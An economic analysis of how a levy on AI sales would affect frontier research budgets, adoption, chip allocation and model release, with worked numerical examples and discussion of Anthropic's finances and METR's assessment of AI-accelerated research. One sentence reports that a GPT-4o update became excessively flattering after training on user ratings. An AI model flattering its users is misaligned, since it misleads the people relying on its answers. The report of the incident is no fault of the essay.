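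The deduction works this well only for a company with enough profit to use it. Akcigit and colleagues also note that corporate tax can reduce research when a company has trouble borrowing and pays for research from its earnings. Patents per inventor fell by about 0.8% for each 1% fall in the share of income inventors kept after personal income tax, but a levy on AI sales would not tax researchers' salaries.

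### General-purpose technologies

AI is more like electricity or the semiconductor than an arthritis drug. A drug is useful as soon as a patient takes it, but electricity and semiconductors became valuable as other industries redesigned their products and work around them. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard theory of such inventions in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). A general-purpose technology is used in many industries, keeps improving, and makes its users' own innovation more productive.

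In their account, research upstream and adoption downstream encourage each other. A better model makes it worthwhile for a software company to build a tool for dentists. More such tools increase demand for models, which makes it worthwhile to develop a better one. Each side ignores part of the benefit its investment brings to the other, so both invest less than would be best for them together.

A charge on either AI developers or the firms that apply AI therefore slows both. Suppose developers cut research by 0.5% for each 1% fall in investment by the firms that apply AI, and those firms cut their investment by 0.5% for each 1% fall in research. A levy that directly reduced research by 4% would end up reducing it by 5.3%. If it also directly reduced the other firms' investment by 4%, both would end up 8% lower. These numbers are invented. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory does not provide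 real ones, and neither do drug studies, because few industries reorganise themselves around a new drug.

Losing sales of everyday AI probably reduces research less than losing sales of frontier models. An accounting firm that sorts invoices with a two-year-old model gains little from better models, so losing its business does little to discourage work on them. A company that builds coding agents wants every improvement it can get, so if a levy made it stop building them, developers would lose a customer with a reason to pay for the next model.

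The theory supports the business exemption in Irwin and colleagues' proposed token tax, because firms that build on AI would not pay the tax. Research would still lose some of its funding from household subscriptions.

### Learning from users

Users could also affect research through the data they provide, even if they pay nothing. They send a model questions its developers didn't think of, rate its answers, and accept or reject its suggestions. Developers can use this data to train the next version, so having fewer users could slow improvement.

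The clearest early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) collected prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, and paid contractors to write and rank answers to them. They used this data to train language models to give the kinds of answers the contractors preferred. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. But the project used only tens of thousands of prompts, and a large developer would still collect that many if it lost a twentieth of its users.

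Other products are improved continuously through use. The company behind the coding tool Cursor reported in September 2025 that it had trained the tool's autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This is good evidence that feedback improves a product, though predicting a programmer's next edit is very different from frontier development.

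User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek used this method in early 2025 to raise a model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to more than 70%, without any feedback from users.

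A levy of ordinary size would reduce user feedback only slightly. If use falls by 4.8%, as in the illustrative developer's central case, the random error in the developer's estimates from user data rises by about 2.5%, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. If use is doubling every year, growth makes up the lost volume in less than four weeks. A percentage levy also takes nothing from free chatbots, which supply a great deal of feedback. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on business customers' data by default, so losing some of those customers would have reduced their training data very little.

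Lost feedback would matter more if a levy ended a whole kind of use. A developer that lost all its customers in law, for example, would find it hard to learn where its models fail at legal work.

### How AI differs from medicine

AI research should respond to a levy faster than drug research responds to changes in its market. Finkelstein points out that a company facing a decade of development may sensibly ignore today's policy, because the policy could change before the product goes on sale. An AI developer can release its next model within a year or so, when a levy passed today would probably still be in force, so a larger response is also more likely.

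Patents, by contrast, are a reason to expect smaller research cuts from AI developers than from drug companies. A drug company with a patent can cut its research and keep selling the same pill for years. An AI developer that did this would soon lose customers to better models, so it needs some of its research just to keep its existing sales. If its sales fell, it would probably cut marketing or accept lower profit before cutting that research.

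In simple models of races, developers spend less when a levy shrinks the prize, though some people expect them to keep spending the same amount regardless of a levy. In a standard model, two equal rivals compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. Each spends a quarter of the prize, so if a levy cuts the prize from 100 to 90, each cuts its spending from 25 to 22.5. Neither falls behind, because both cut by the same amount.

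The race argument is stronger if the levy doesn't apply to much of the prize. A developer may want a stronger model mainly to speed up its own research, or because its founders care about building it first. If half the prize were exempt in this way, the same levy would cut the total prize from 100 to 95, and each rival would spend 5% less instead of 10% less. Expecting much larger sales in the future doesn't protect research in the same way, because a lasting percentage levy would apply to those sales too.

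AI developers also sell one model to many markets, whereas a drug company can stop research on arthritis and continue it on heart disease. If a 10% levy covers only legal services, and they provide 5% of a developer's sales, a developer that absorbs the levy loses at most 0.5% of its revenue. It has little reason to change its research, which serves all its other customers too. A narrow levy should therefore affect AI research less than a change in the market for one disease's drugs affects research on that disease. A levy on the whole American market would cover more of the developer's sales, so it could affect research more.

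### A range for the illustrative developer

The drug estimates have to be applied to the fall in what an AI developer has left after paying to serve its customers, not to the fall in its receipts. When a drug's market shrinks because there are fewer patients, the company's sales and production costs fall together. An AI developer that absorbs part of a levy saves nothing on serving the customers it keeps, so the amount it has left falls by a larger percentage than its receipts. In the central case for a 10% levy, receipts fall by 9.5% and the amount left falls by 12.7%. With a 3% levy, the amount left falls by 3.9%. The table applies different responses to the 12.7% and 3.9% falls.

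| Fall in research for each 1% fall in what is left after serving costs | 10% levy | 3% levy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% (Dubois and colleagues) | −2.9% | −0.9% |
| 0.5% | −6.3% | −2.0% |
| 1% (in proportion, as in Acemoglu and Linn) | −12.7% | −3.9% |
| 1.5% (top of the review's range) | −19.0% | −5.9% |

A response of 0.5% is a reasonable central assumption. I set it above Dubois and colleagues' estimate to allow for AI's faster development and for the loop between research and adoption. It is less than proportional because comparisons between diseases overstate changes in total research, and because AI developers do research partly for reasons that a levy on sales doesn't affect. Most of the drug studies count new drugs, not research spending. If the easiest discoveries come first, a company that cuts its research budget by 10% loses fewer than 10% of its discoveries, so budgets may fall by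 more than these percentages.

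## How frontier research is paid for, and what a smaller budget delays

Until recently, the leading AI developers spent far more than they earned, and investors covered the difference. They could not pay for new research out of earnings from existing products, as drug companies usually do. A levy on sales harms a developer funded by investors less than one that relies on its sales, unless the levy also deters investors.

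### Who pays for the research

In 2025 Anthropic's customers covered less than half of its spending. Epoch AI, based on reporting by The Information, puts the company's expenses that year at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. OpenAI relied on outside money even more, spending $34 billion and taking in $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Anthropic's financial position then changed quickly. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for January to September 2026 and an operating loss of only $1.3 billion, based on the company's securities filings.

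| | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (projected) | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for those nine months, but this figure is a poor measure of its ability to pay for research. Some investors had lent it money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As the company's value rose, the shares it owed them became more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Strauss and O'Reilly attribute $94.3 billion of the loss to these notes and similar contracts.

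Anthropic has used up little of its investors' money. By October it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so everything it had built until then had cost investors about $10 billion net. A round in late May brought in $65 billion, Tully reports, and the stock listing in November raised about $81 billion more, according to the Associated Press. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash, and it spent only $482 million on equipment.

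Anthropic could spend so little on equipment because other companies bought the chips and it promised to pay for using them. It typically signs these contracts 12 to 18 months ahead. Its equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom come to $161 billion over five years. A lease works like a loan, since the company gets the chips now and owes the payments whether or not it has the customers. Tully counts seven large compute contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

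OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The 2026 commitment is nearly four times its 2025 revenue, so it probably still needs a lot of outside money. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory can draw on their parent companies' profits instead. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, earns money by renting some of its data-centre capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google.

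It is harder to tell how much of this compute goes to research. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. But both companies' totals include the cost of serving customers.

If Anthropic spent 40% of its third-quarter revenue on serving customers, the same share as the illustrative developer, that came to about $6.8 billion and left about $3.1 billion of compute for research. At 30%, about $4.8 billion was left. In either case, final training runs probably took a small part of the research compute, as Epoch AI estimates they did at OpenAI.

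These accounts also make PitchBook's June estimate of a 44% gross margin look low. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute, including compute for research, or 48% of its $11.6 billion in revenue. For its margin to be as low as 44%, it would need large serving costs besides compute, which could include payments to cloud companies. More than 40% of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays them.

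### Research that lives on current margins

A developer with no reserves and no willing investors can spend only the revenue left after the cost of serving its customers. If a levy cuts that amount by 13%, research spending also falls by about 13%, or by more if the developer protects salaries and marketing from cuts.

No frontier developer is quite in this position. Anthropic's accounts come closest, but at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. If it had absorbed half of a 10% levy, it would have lost about $850 million in the third quarter. At that rate, it would lose $3.4 billion a year, which its cash, investments and credit would cover for 43 years.

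That overstates the company's financial security, because the same reserves equal only about a sixth of its $895.4 billion in commitments. The payments stretch over roughly two decades, Rijo notes, and Anthropic needs customers to fund most of them. Kahn warns that they would reduce its margins if demand slowed. Anthropic would still owe the payments it cannot cancel and would have to cut spending elsewhere, possibly on research.

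The third quarter was a small test of whether Anthropic cuts back when its margin shrinks. Its operating result fell by about $1.5 billion, from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The drop was nearly twice what the levy would have cost it that quarter. Yet its compute spending rose by 77%, while revenue rose by 47%. The test is weak because much of the new compute must have served customers, and because the drop included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations with shares. But the company was clearly willing to run a loss to get more chips, even at short-term prices.

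### Investors who bet on later profits

OpenAI in 2025 depended on investors who expected large profits years later, and so did Anthropic until this year. For a developer funded this way, a permanent levy can reduce research before the government has collected anything.

Suppose investors expect the illustrative developer to mature into a company with sales of 100, serving costs of 40, other costs of 40 and a profit of 20. In the central case, the levy cuts that profit by 7.6, to 12.4. If investors value the company at a fixed multiple of its future profit, its value falls by 38% as soon as they believe the levy is coming and will last. Starting the levy in three years doesn't reduce this fall if they expected no profit before then.

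The company can still raise money, but on worse terms. Suppose it was worth 540 and wanted to raise 60 for research. Without the levy, it would sell new investors 10% of itself. After the levy is announced, it is worth 335, so raising 60 means selling 15%. The founders might agree to that, or they might sell only 10% and raise 37.

PitchBook's June analysis found that a $965 billion valuation for Anthropic required gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Below a gross margin of 35%, fair value dropped by 70% to 81%. Starting from PitchBook's gross margin of 44%, a 10% levy absorbed in full would leave Anthropic with 34% of its original sales after serving costs and the levy. If it passed on half, it would keep 39%, before accounting for any fall in use.

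Investors may not react so strongly. A 3% levy like Casar's would cost the mature developer about 2.3 of its profit of 20, or 12% of its value. Investors may also expect a later Congress to repeal the levy. And their revenue estimates already span a range of more than $100 billion, so a few percent either way might not change many investment decisions.

### Rivals who keep spending

A developer may also keep up its research regardless of the return, because it expects to lose everything if it falls behind. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. A company that believes this would rather sell more equity than cut research.

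Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory could maintain their research spending longest under a levy, because their parent companies have other income. If the illustrative developer belonged to a company that earned another 600 a year from advertising, the 7.6 the developer lost to the levy would be about 1% of what the group had to spend. The parent could easily replace that money, but would do so only as long as it thought the race to develop frontier models was worth winning.

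There is also some evidence that developers will sometimes accept a delay. In November Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, although Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus in October that the company would not slow down on its own. Most of its research continued, however, so the sacrifice was smaller than the announcement might suggest.

### How long a budget takes to catch up

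A growing budget eventually makes up for a cut. The time it takes is:

delay in years = ln(budget without the levy ÷ budget with it) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If budgets double every year, a levy that cut a budget in half would delay its growth by exactly one year.

If the illustrative developer spends everything left after serving costs on research, the levy cuts its research budget from 60 to 52.4. The budget then has to grow by about 14.5% to get back to 60. If it doubles every year, that takes ln(60 ÷ 52.4) ÷ ln(2) = 0.195 years, or about ten weeks.

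Now suppose research costs 120 and investors steadily provide the other 60. The budget falls by 6.3%, from 120 to 112.4, and the delay is about five weeks. The central assumption drawn from the drug studies is also a 6.3% cut, but this is a coincidence.

The table adds an investor who provides 37 instead of 60 because of the lower valuation. It also shows what happens if budgets quadruple every year, as Anthropic's total compute spending has.

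| How research is paid for | Budget before and after | Delay if budgets double yearly | Delay if they quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin alone | 60 → 52.4 | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Half from investors, who keep paying 60 | 120 → 112.4 | 5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Half from investors, who cut back to 37 | 120 → 89.6 | 22 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Reserves or a parent replace the loss | 120 → 120 | None | None |

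Investors' reaction to a levy affects the delay to frontier research more than the levy itself does. Outside funding halves the delay if investors keep investing as before, but doubles it if they pay less because the company is worth less. Their reaction depends mostly on whether they think the levy will last.

Every delay is longer when research budgets grow more slowly. If they grew by only 25% a year, as they might once the boom ends, the developer that funds its research from its margin would need about seven months to catch up.

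All of these delays are short compared with the delay a deliberate slowdown could cause. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for outsiders to check how AI companies use their chips. Their example is a hypothetical company that cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%. With budgets doubling yearly, the cut would put the company about 1.7 years behind.

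### Why the budget delay is longer than the price delay

The same 10% levy delayed adoption by about a week for a firm waiting for a cheap enough model. A tax on using AI therefore seems to hold back research budgets ten times as long as it holds back adoption.

Two assumptions produce this result. The first is that the developer absorbs half of the levy, so buyers pay 5% more and the developer's margin falls by 13%. Measured in logarithms, as the formula requires, the fall in margin is about 2.8 times the rise in price. The second is that the price of a given level of ability falls 13-fold a year while budgets double, so a gap in prices closes about 3.7 times as fast as a gap in budgets. Multiplying the two ratios gives roughly ten.

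Other reasonable assumptions remove or narrow the gap between the research delay and the adoption delay. If budgets quadruple and investors consistently cover half of them, the research delay is 17 days, the same as the adoption delay calculated from Ramp's average prices. If developers pass on the whole levy and the elasticity is −1, adoption is delayed by two weeks, and the budget of a developer that relies on its margin for funding is delayed by seven weeks.

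### Why a late budget doesn't mean an equally late model

When a levy takes effect, a developer keeps its existing methods, data and trained models but adds to them more slowly. If a model's abilities depend on all the research done so far, they gradually fall behind what they would have been without the levy.

Suppose research spending has doubled every year for a long time and a levy then cuts it by 13%. After six months, total research to date is about three weeks behind where it would have been. It is five weeks behind after a year and nine after three. The delay never exceeds about ten weeks, which is how far the cut sets back the budget itself.

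Diminishing returns make the loss of ability look small, but they don't necessarily shorten the time needed to recover it. If each doubling of total research adds 10 points to a model's score on some test, a 13% shortfall in that total lowers the score by only 2 points. At the old rate of progress, gaining those 2 points would still take ten weeks.

In practice the delay should be somewhat shorter, because a developer that has to cut experiments will drop the least promising ones first, and because chips keep improving. If each dollar bought 40% more computing every year, the developer's computing power would grow 2.8-fold in the time its budget took to double, which is one year. It would then return to its old amount of computing in about seven weeks instead of ten.

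A constant levy, even a permanent one, affects a developer's budget like a one-time cut. The budget drops and then keeps doubling at the same rate, so a developer that is ten weeks behind in 2028 is still ten weeks behind in 2032.

### When growth itself would slow

The delay keeps getting longer only if the levy reduces the research budget's growth rate, not just its level. A levy that kept rising would do this. If it took another 13% of the budget every year, the developer would be almost a year behind after five years. Casar's bill raises its rates as unemployment rises, so it could have this effect for a time if AI steadily put people out of work.

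A levy also slows growth when a developer's own research creates the sales that pay for its next round of research. Suppose each $1 spent on research produces $2 of margin the following year, and the developer has no other money. Without a levy, its research budget doubles every year. If a levy takes 13% of each year's margin, the budget grows by 74% a year and doubles every 15 months. Outside money weakens this effect because investors can keep research growing while sales catch up. A levy therefore slows a developer more once it is self-supporting, which is roughly where Anthropic was heading in 2026.

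A similar loop arises if AI does much of the research, because a cut this year leaves the developer with a weaker research tool next year. In the extreme case where progress depends on AI and a fixed supply of computing, 13% less computing means each advance takes about 15% longer. A capability two years away would arrive 15 weeks late, and one four years away 30 weeks late.

Anthropic's research may be getting closer to that case. In an amended filing in early November, the company warned that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress, Rijo reports. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

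### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security around the model's parameters and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

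The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the pause to delay AI capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model of AI progress, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. In the model, one pretraining run is delayed while the company's other research continues. The forecasters think the model slightly underestimates the delay.

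Amodei and the forecasters were measuring different things. A company can lose its lead in six weeks, since a rival's next model may come out first. But during those weeks Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and finding better methods, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn.

The same group expects a much larger effect from a rule Amodei also proposed, which would make a developer wait before using each new model for its own AI research. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians from very wide ranges.

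Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model themselves. They found that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They consider this effect modest and attribute it to researchers being able to keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their results agree reasonably well with Lifland's, but both come from the same forecasting model, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

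The total delay from a waiting period can exceed the wait itself because the rule applies to every new model, whereas the pretraining pause happens once. Each generation of models starts helping with research later than it would have, and these delays add up.

A levy would also apply every year, but it would take money rather than time. The pause involved 42 days of waiting and delayed progress by 2 or 3 days. At the same ratio, a research budget that was ten weeks behind would delay new capabilities by three to five days. The delay from a levy would probably be longer, because Anthropic kept its experiments going during the pause, while a developer with 13% less money would have to drop some. If it cut everything in proportion, the delay could approach the full ten weeks over several years. A developer that could choose what to cut would try to keep the delay closer to three to five days,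 for example by starting its final training run a little later and leaving its experiments alone.

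## Whether chips freed from customers go to research

The delays calculated so far all occur because a levy leaves the developer with less money. But a developer does this year's research on chips it has already bought or rented, and a levy on sales doesn't take those away. It only makes serving customers less profitable. If the developer responds by moving some chips from serving customers to research, the levy would speed up frontier development, at least for a while.

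### How a developer divides its chips

Suppose a developer's stock of chips is fixed at K this year. It uses I chips for customers and R for research, so I + R = K. In either use, each extra chip is worth less than the one before, because the developer starts with its best-paying customers and most promising experiments. It has already paid for the chips, so nearly all the revenue from an extra customer is profit.

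The levy takes a share t of what customers pay. Research leads to better models, which bring in later sales that the levy will also tax. But some of the value of research, such as internal use or a lead over rivals, never becomes a sale.

The developer gets the most from its chips when one more would be worth the same in either use:

(1 − t) × marginal customer profit = (1 − t) × marginal taxed research value + marginal untaxed research value

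"Marginal" means what one more chip would add, before the levy. Dividing by (1 − t) gives:

marginal customer profit = marginal taxed research value + marginal untaxed research value ÷ (1 − t)

A higher levy makes the last term larger, so the developer moves chips to research until the two sides are equal again. If all the value of research comes from later sales taxed at the same rate, the levy takes the same share of the return from either use of a chip, so the last term is zero and the split doesn't change.

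Suppose the value of each use grows with the logarithm of the number of chips in it, so that doubling the chips always adds the same amount of value. An extra chip is then worth a fixed weight divided by the number of chips already in that use, and the best split is in proportion to the weights. Take invented weights of 5 for customers, 3 for taxed research value and 2 for untaxed research value. The two research weights add up to 5, so without a levy customers and research each get half the chips.

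A 20% levy cuts the customers' weight to 4 and the taxed research weight to 2.4, but leaves the untaxed weight at 2. Research's share therefore rises to 4.4 out of 8.4, or 52.4%. The share is 58.3% with a 50% levy and 50.3% with a 3% levy, the starting rate on revenue in Casar's bill.

The earlier result that users pay nothing extra when capacity is fixed no longer holds here, because research can use the chips that would otherwise sit idle. In the example, a 20% levy leaves customers with 4.8% fewer chips and raises the price they pay, so it slows diffusion and speeds up research.

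### Temporary and announced levies

A temporary levy moves more chips to research than a permanent one. Suppose Congress taxes AI sales for a year, and this year's research will produce a model to sell next year. The developer can avoid the levy by doing research now and selling later, so the levy doesn't reduce the value of research. With a 20% levy, the weights are 4 for customers and 5 for research, and research's share of chips rises to 55.6%.

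A levy passed by Congress now but starting next year has the opposite effect. Only this year's sales are untaxed, so the developer has a reason to sell as much as it can now and leave research for later. The table shows the share of chips that goes to research in each case, compared with 50% without a levy.

| | 10% levy | 20% levy | 50% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force now and permanent | 51.1% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
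| In force now, ends before the research pays off | 52.6% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Starts only when the research pays off | 48.5% | 46.8% | 41.2% |

A developer that expects the levy rate to rise faces a milder version of the last case. Under Casar's bill, that means any developer that expects unemployment to rise.

### When the developer has fewer chips

A slightly smaller chip stock would cancel research's gain. Under a permanent 20% levy, research gets 52.4% of the chips, but if the stock is 4.5% smaller, that is the same number of chips as before the levy. Under a 10% levy, a 2.1% smaller stock cancels the gain. A developer whose stock quadruples every year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, makes up a 4.5% shortfall in about 12 days. So if new chips arrive two weeks late because the developer was slower to order them, research is no better off.

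How far the stock of chips would shrink depends on whether the developer can return chips and what rent it pays. Suppose the weights are the same, and the developer has 10 chips and can rent more or return some at a rent of 1 each. With a 20% levy and an unchanged rent, it wants only 4 chips for customers and 4.4 for research, so it returns the other 1.6. Research falls from 5 chips to 4.4, a 12% loss, because part of what it produces is now worth less and the developer can return chips it doesn't need instead of finding a use for them.

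The rent would have to fall by 12% for research to keep its original 5 chips. That could happen if the levy covered most of the companies bidding for chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Many of the other users also sell AI services, so a levy across many countries might cover them.

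Brokers told The Information that some AI developers with too many chips were already renting them out. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* raises the possibility that these companies had committed to more than they could use. Startups that rented out their spare chips evidently preferred the income to running more experiments.

For a large developer, it is more accurate to assume a fixed stock of chips in the first year or two. Anthropic can't cancel most of its big compute contracts, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) cited the company's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. After the first year or two, a developer can order less compute. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof calls a flat token tax a poor tool against the risks of more capable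 models, but grants that it would indirectly slow the loop in which revenue attracts the investment that pays for research.

A shortage of cash can also affect how a developer divides its chips before any contract ends. A developer that moves chips to research gives up sales today and still has to pay for the chips. If a 20% levy left it so short of cash that it valued a dollar of sales now at $1.10, the weight on customers would be 4.4 instead of 4. That equals the weight on research, so no chips would move. If it were any shorter of cash, it would move chips from research to customers.

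### How developers have divided scarce chips

Anthropic's recent spending fits the idea that a developer will favour research over paying customers. In 2025 it spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, so research took 60% of the total. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was about seven times that of an average half of 2025. Yet most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for those six months still went to research, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

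Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's capacity was falling short of demand and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. So the company was turning away paid work while it spent most of its compute budget on research.

That looks like a developer that values research chips highly, but there are other explanations. Axios points out that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, so Anthropic may have underestimated demand. Outages also tend to come at busy hours, and a company that moved enough chips to customers to cover the busiest hour would have more than they need for the rest of the day. Low prices could also explain the shortage, since a company that charges less than customers would pay will always have some it can't serve.

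(Downing's split also means that the illustrative developer's serving costs are too high for Anthropic. Less than a third of $8.9 billion is at most 18% of the half-year's revenue, though serving customers involves other costs besides compute. If the split was similar in the third quarter, more than $6.5 billion of compute went to something other than customers, well above the $3 billion to $5 billion suggested by serving costs of 30% to 40%.)

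If customers use only a third of the chips, fewer can also move to research. If research starts with two-thirds of the stock and the ratio of taxed to untaxed research value stays the same, a 20% levy raises research's share to 68.8%, which gives researchers 3% more chips instead of 4.8%.

Not every chip can switch to research. The developer may not control those on cloud companies' platforms, and a final training run needs a very large number of chips connected closely together. But a lot of research doesn't need that. Dean and Larsen count evaluations, internal coding agents and the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as internal inference, and chips set up to answer customers can do this work. Their plan for slowing AI depends on moving a lot of compute from research to customers, whose share rises to 51% in their example.

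In the same example, 7% of compute is idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use. Another 2% serves customers whose conversations are used for training, so research would lose some of its data if that compute were taken away from them.

Staff are harder to move than chips because a salesperson can't run experiments, and a team that keeps a service online for banks has obligations to those banks. But researchers do seem able to use more chips. According to Barlark's AI-written article *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an Anthropic researcher interviewed for an outside assessment was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

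### What internal use is worth

That assessment is the best public evidence of what a developer gains by using its own models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

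The public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

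Outsiders can't confirm much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, so METR couldn't verify that division.

If progress doubled, researchers must have sped up by more than that, since they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they would have to speed up perhaps 10-fold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated a lower bound of 2-fold, based on Anthropic merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the method.

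Faster researchers make research chips more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI makes each researcher 10 times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, an extra chip produces about 3.5 times as much progress as before. This gives a company a strong reason to use more chips for research. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic did so, and that the extra chips explain enough of its acceleration that AI accounts for less than half.

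Tadepalli assumes that extra research compute doesn't get more expensive as a company uses more of it. Barlark notes that this is probably false, since the chips have to come from new purchases, from training or from serving customers. A levy on sales makes it cheaper to take chips away from serving customers. If a chip earns $100 from customers, moving it to research costs the company $100 in lost revenue without a levy and $80 with a 20% levy.

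By the same formula, this would advance the frontier only slightly. In the main example, a permanent 20% levy gives research 4.8% more chips, and software progress speeds up by 2.1%. After a year, the developer would be about eight days ahead of where it would be without the levy. If it could instead return chips at an unchanged rent, research would have 12% fewer, and the developer would be about three weeks behind. Even eight days may be an overestimate, because METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the next year. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can get more research compute when it needs it, but it could also mean that a few extra chips wouldn't help much.

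METR's result doesn't make the effect of a levy much larger either. A faster way to build models is worth a lot, but if the company sells those models, a permanent levy eventually taxes the benefit. Even if the untaxed weight in the example doubled from 2 to 4, a 20% levy would give research 5.5% more chips instead of 4.8%, because research would already have most of the chips without the levy.

Some of the chips might go to safety research, which does not necessarily advance the frontier. Anthropic said safety made up about 6% of its research compute for one week in July, according to EconoTimes, so a proportional share of the freed chips would be small. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by quevivasbien, summarises a model in which rival developers divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, when the rivals are identical, cheaper compute leads to more safety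 only if safety work gains more from scaling up than performance work does. A levy that pushed down chip rents could therefore help or harm safety.

### Keeping the best models in-house

A levy on sales also gives a developer a reason to keep a model private. Suppose releasing a new model would bring in 100 a year more than continuing to sell the old one. Keeping it private is worth 90 a year, because rivals can't study its answers and the company's own researchers get all the chips that run it. Without a levy, the company releases the model. A 20% levy cuts the gain from release to 80, so the company keeps it private.

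The 90 has to be value that the levy won't tax later. If most of it came from selling a better model the following year, a permanent levy would tax that too, and releasing the current model would still be the better choice. A temporary levy is more likely to cause a delay, since the company could use the model privately until the tax ended and then sell it.

Developers already keep some of their strongest models private without a levy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's speed-up is hard to see in its public models but clear once the unreleased ones are included. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. A levy would therefore add to an existing incentive. A 3% levy would change the decision to release a model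 only if the model were worth almost exactly as much to the developer in private use as on sale.

Competition limits how much developers withhold their best models, because customers may buy similar ones from a rival. A fixed charge per token would also give developers less reason to withhold their best models than their cheap ones, because it raises a high price by a smaller percentage.

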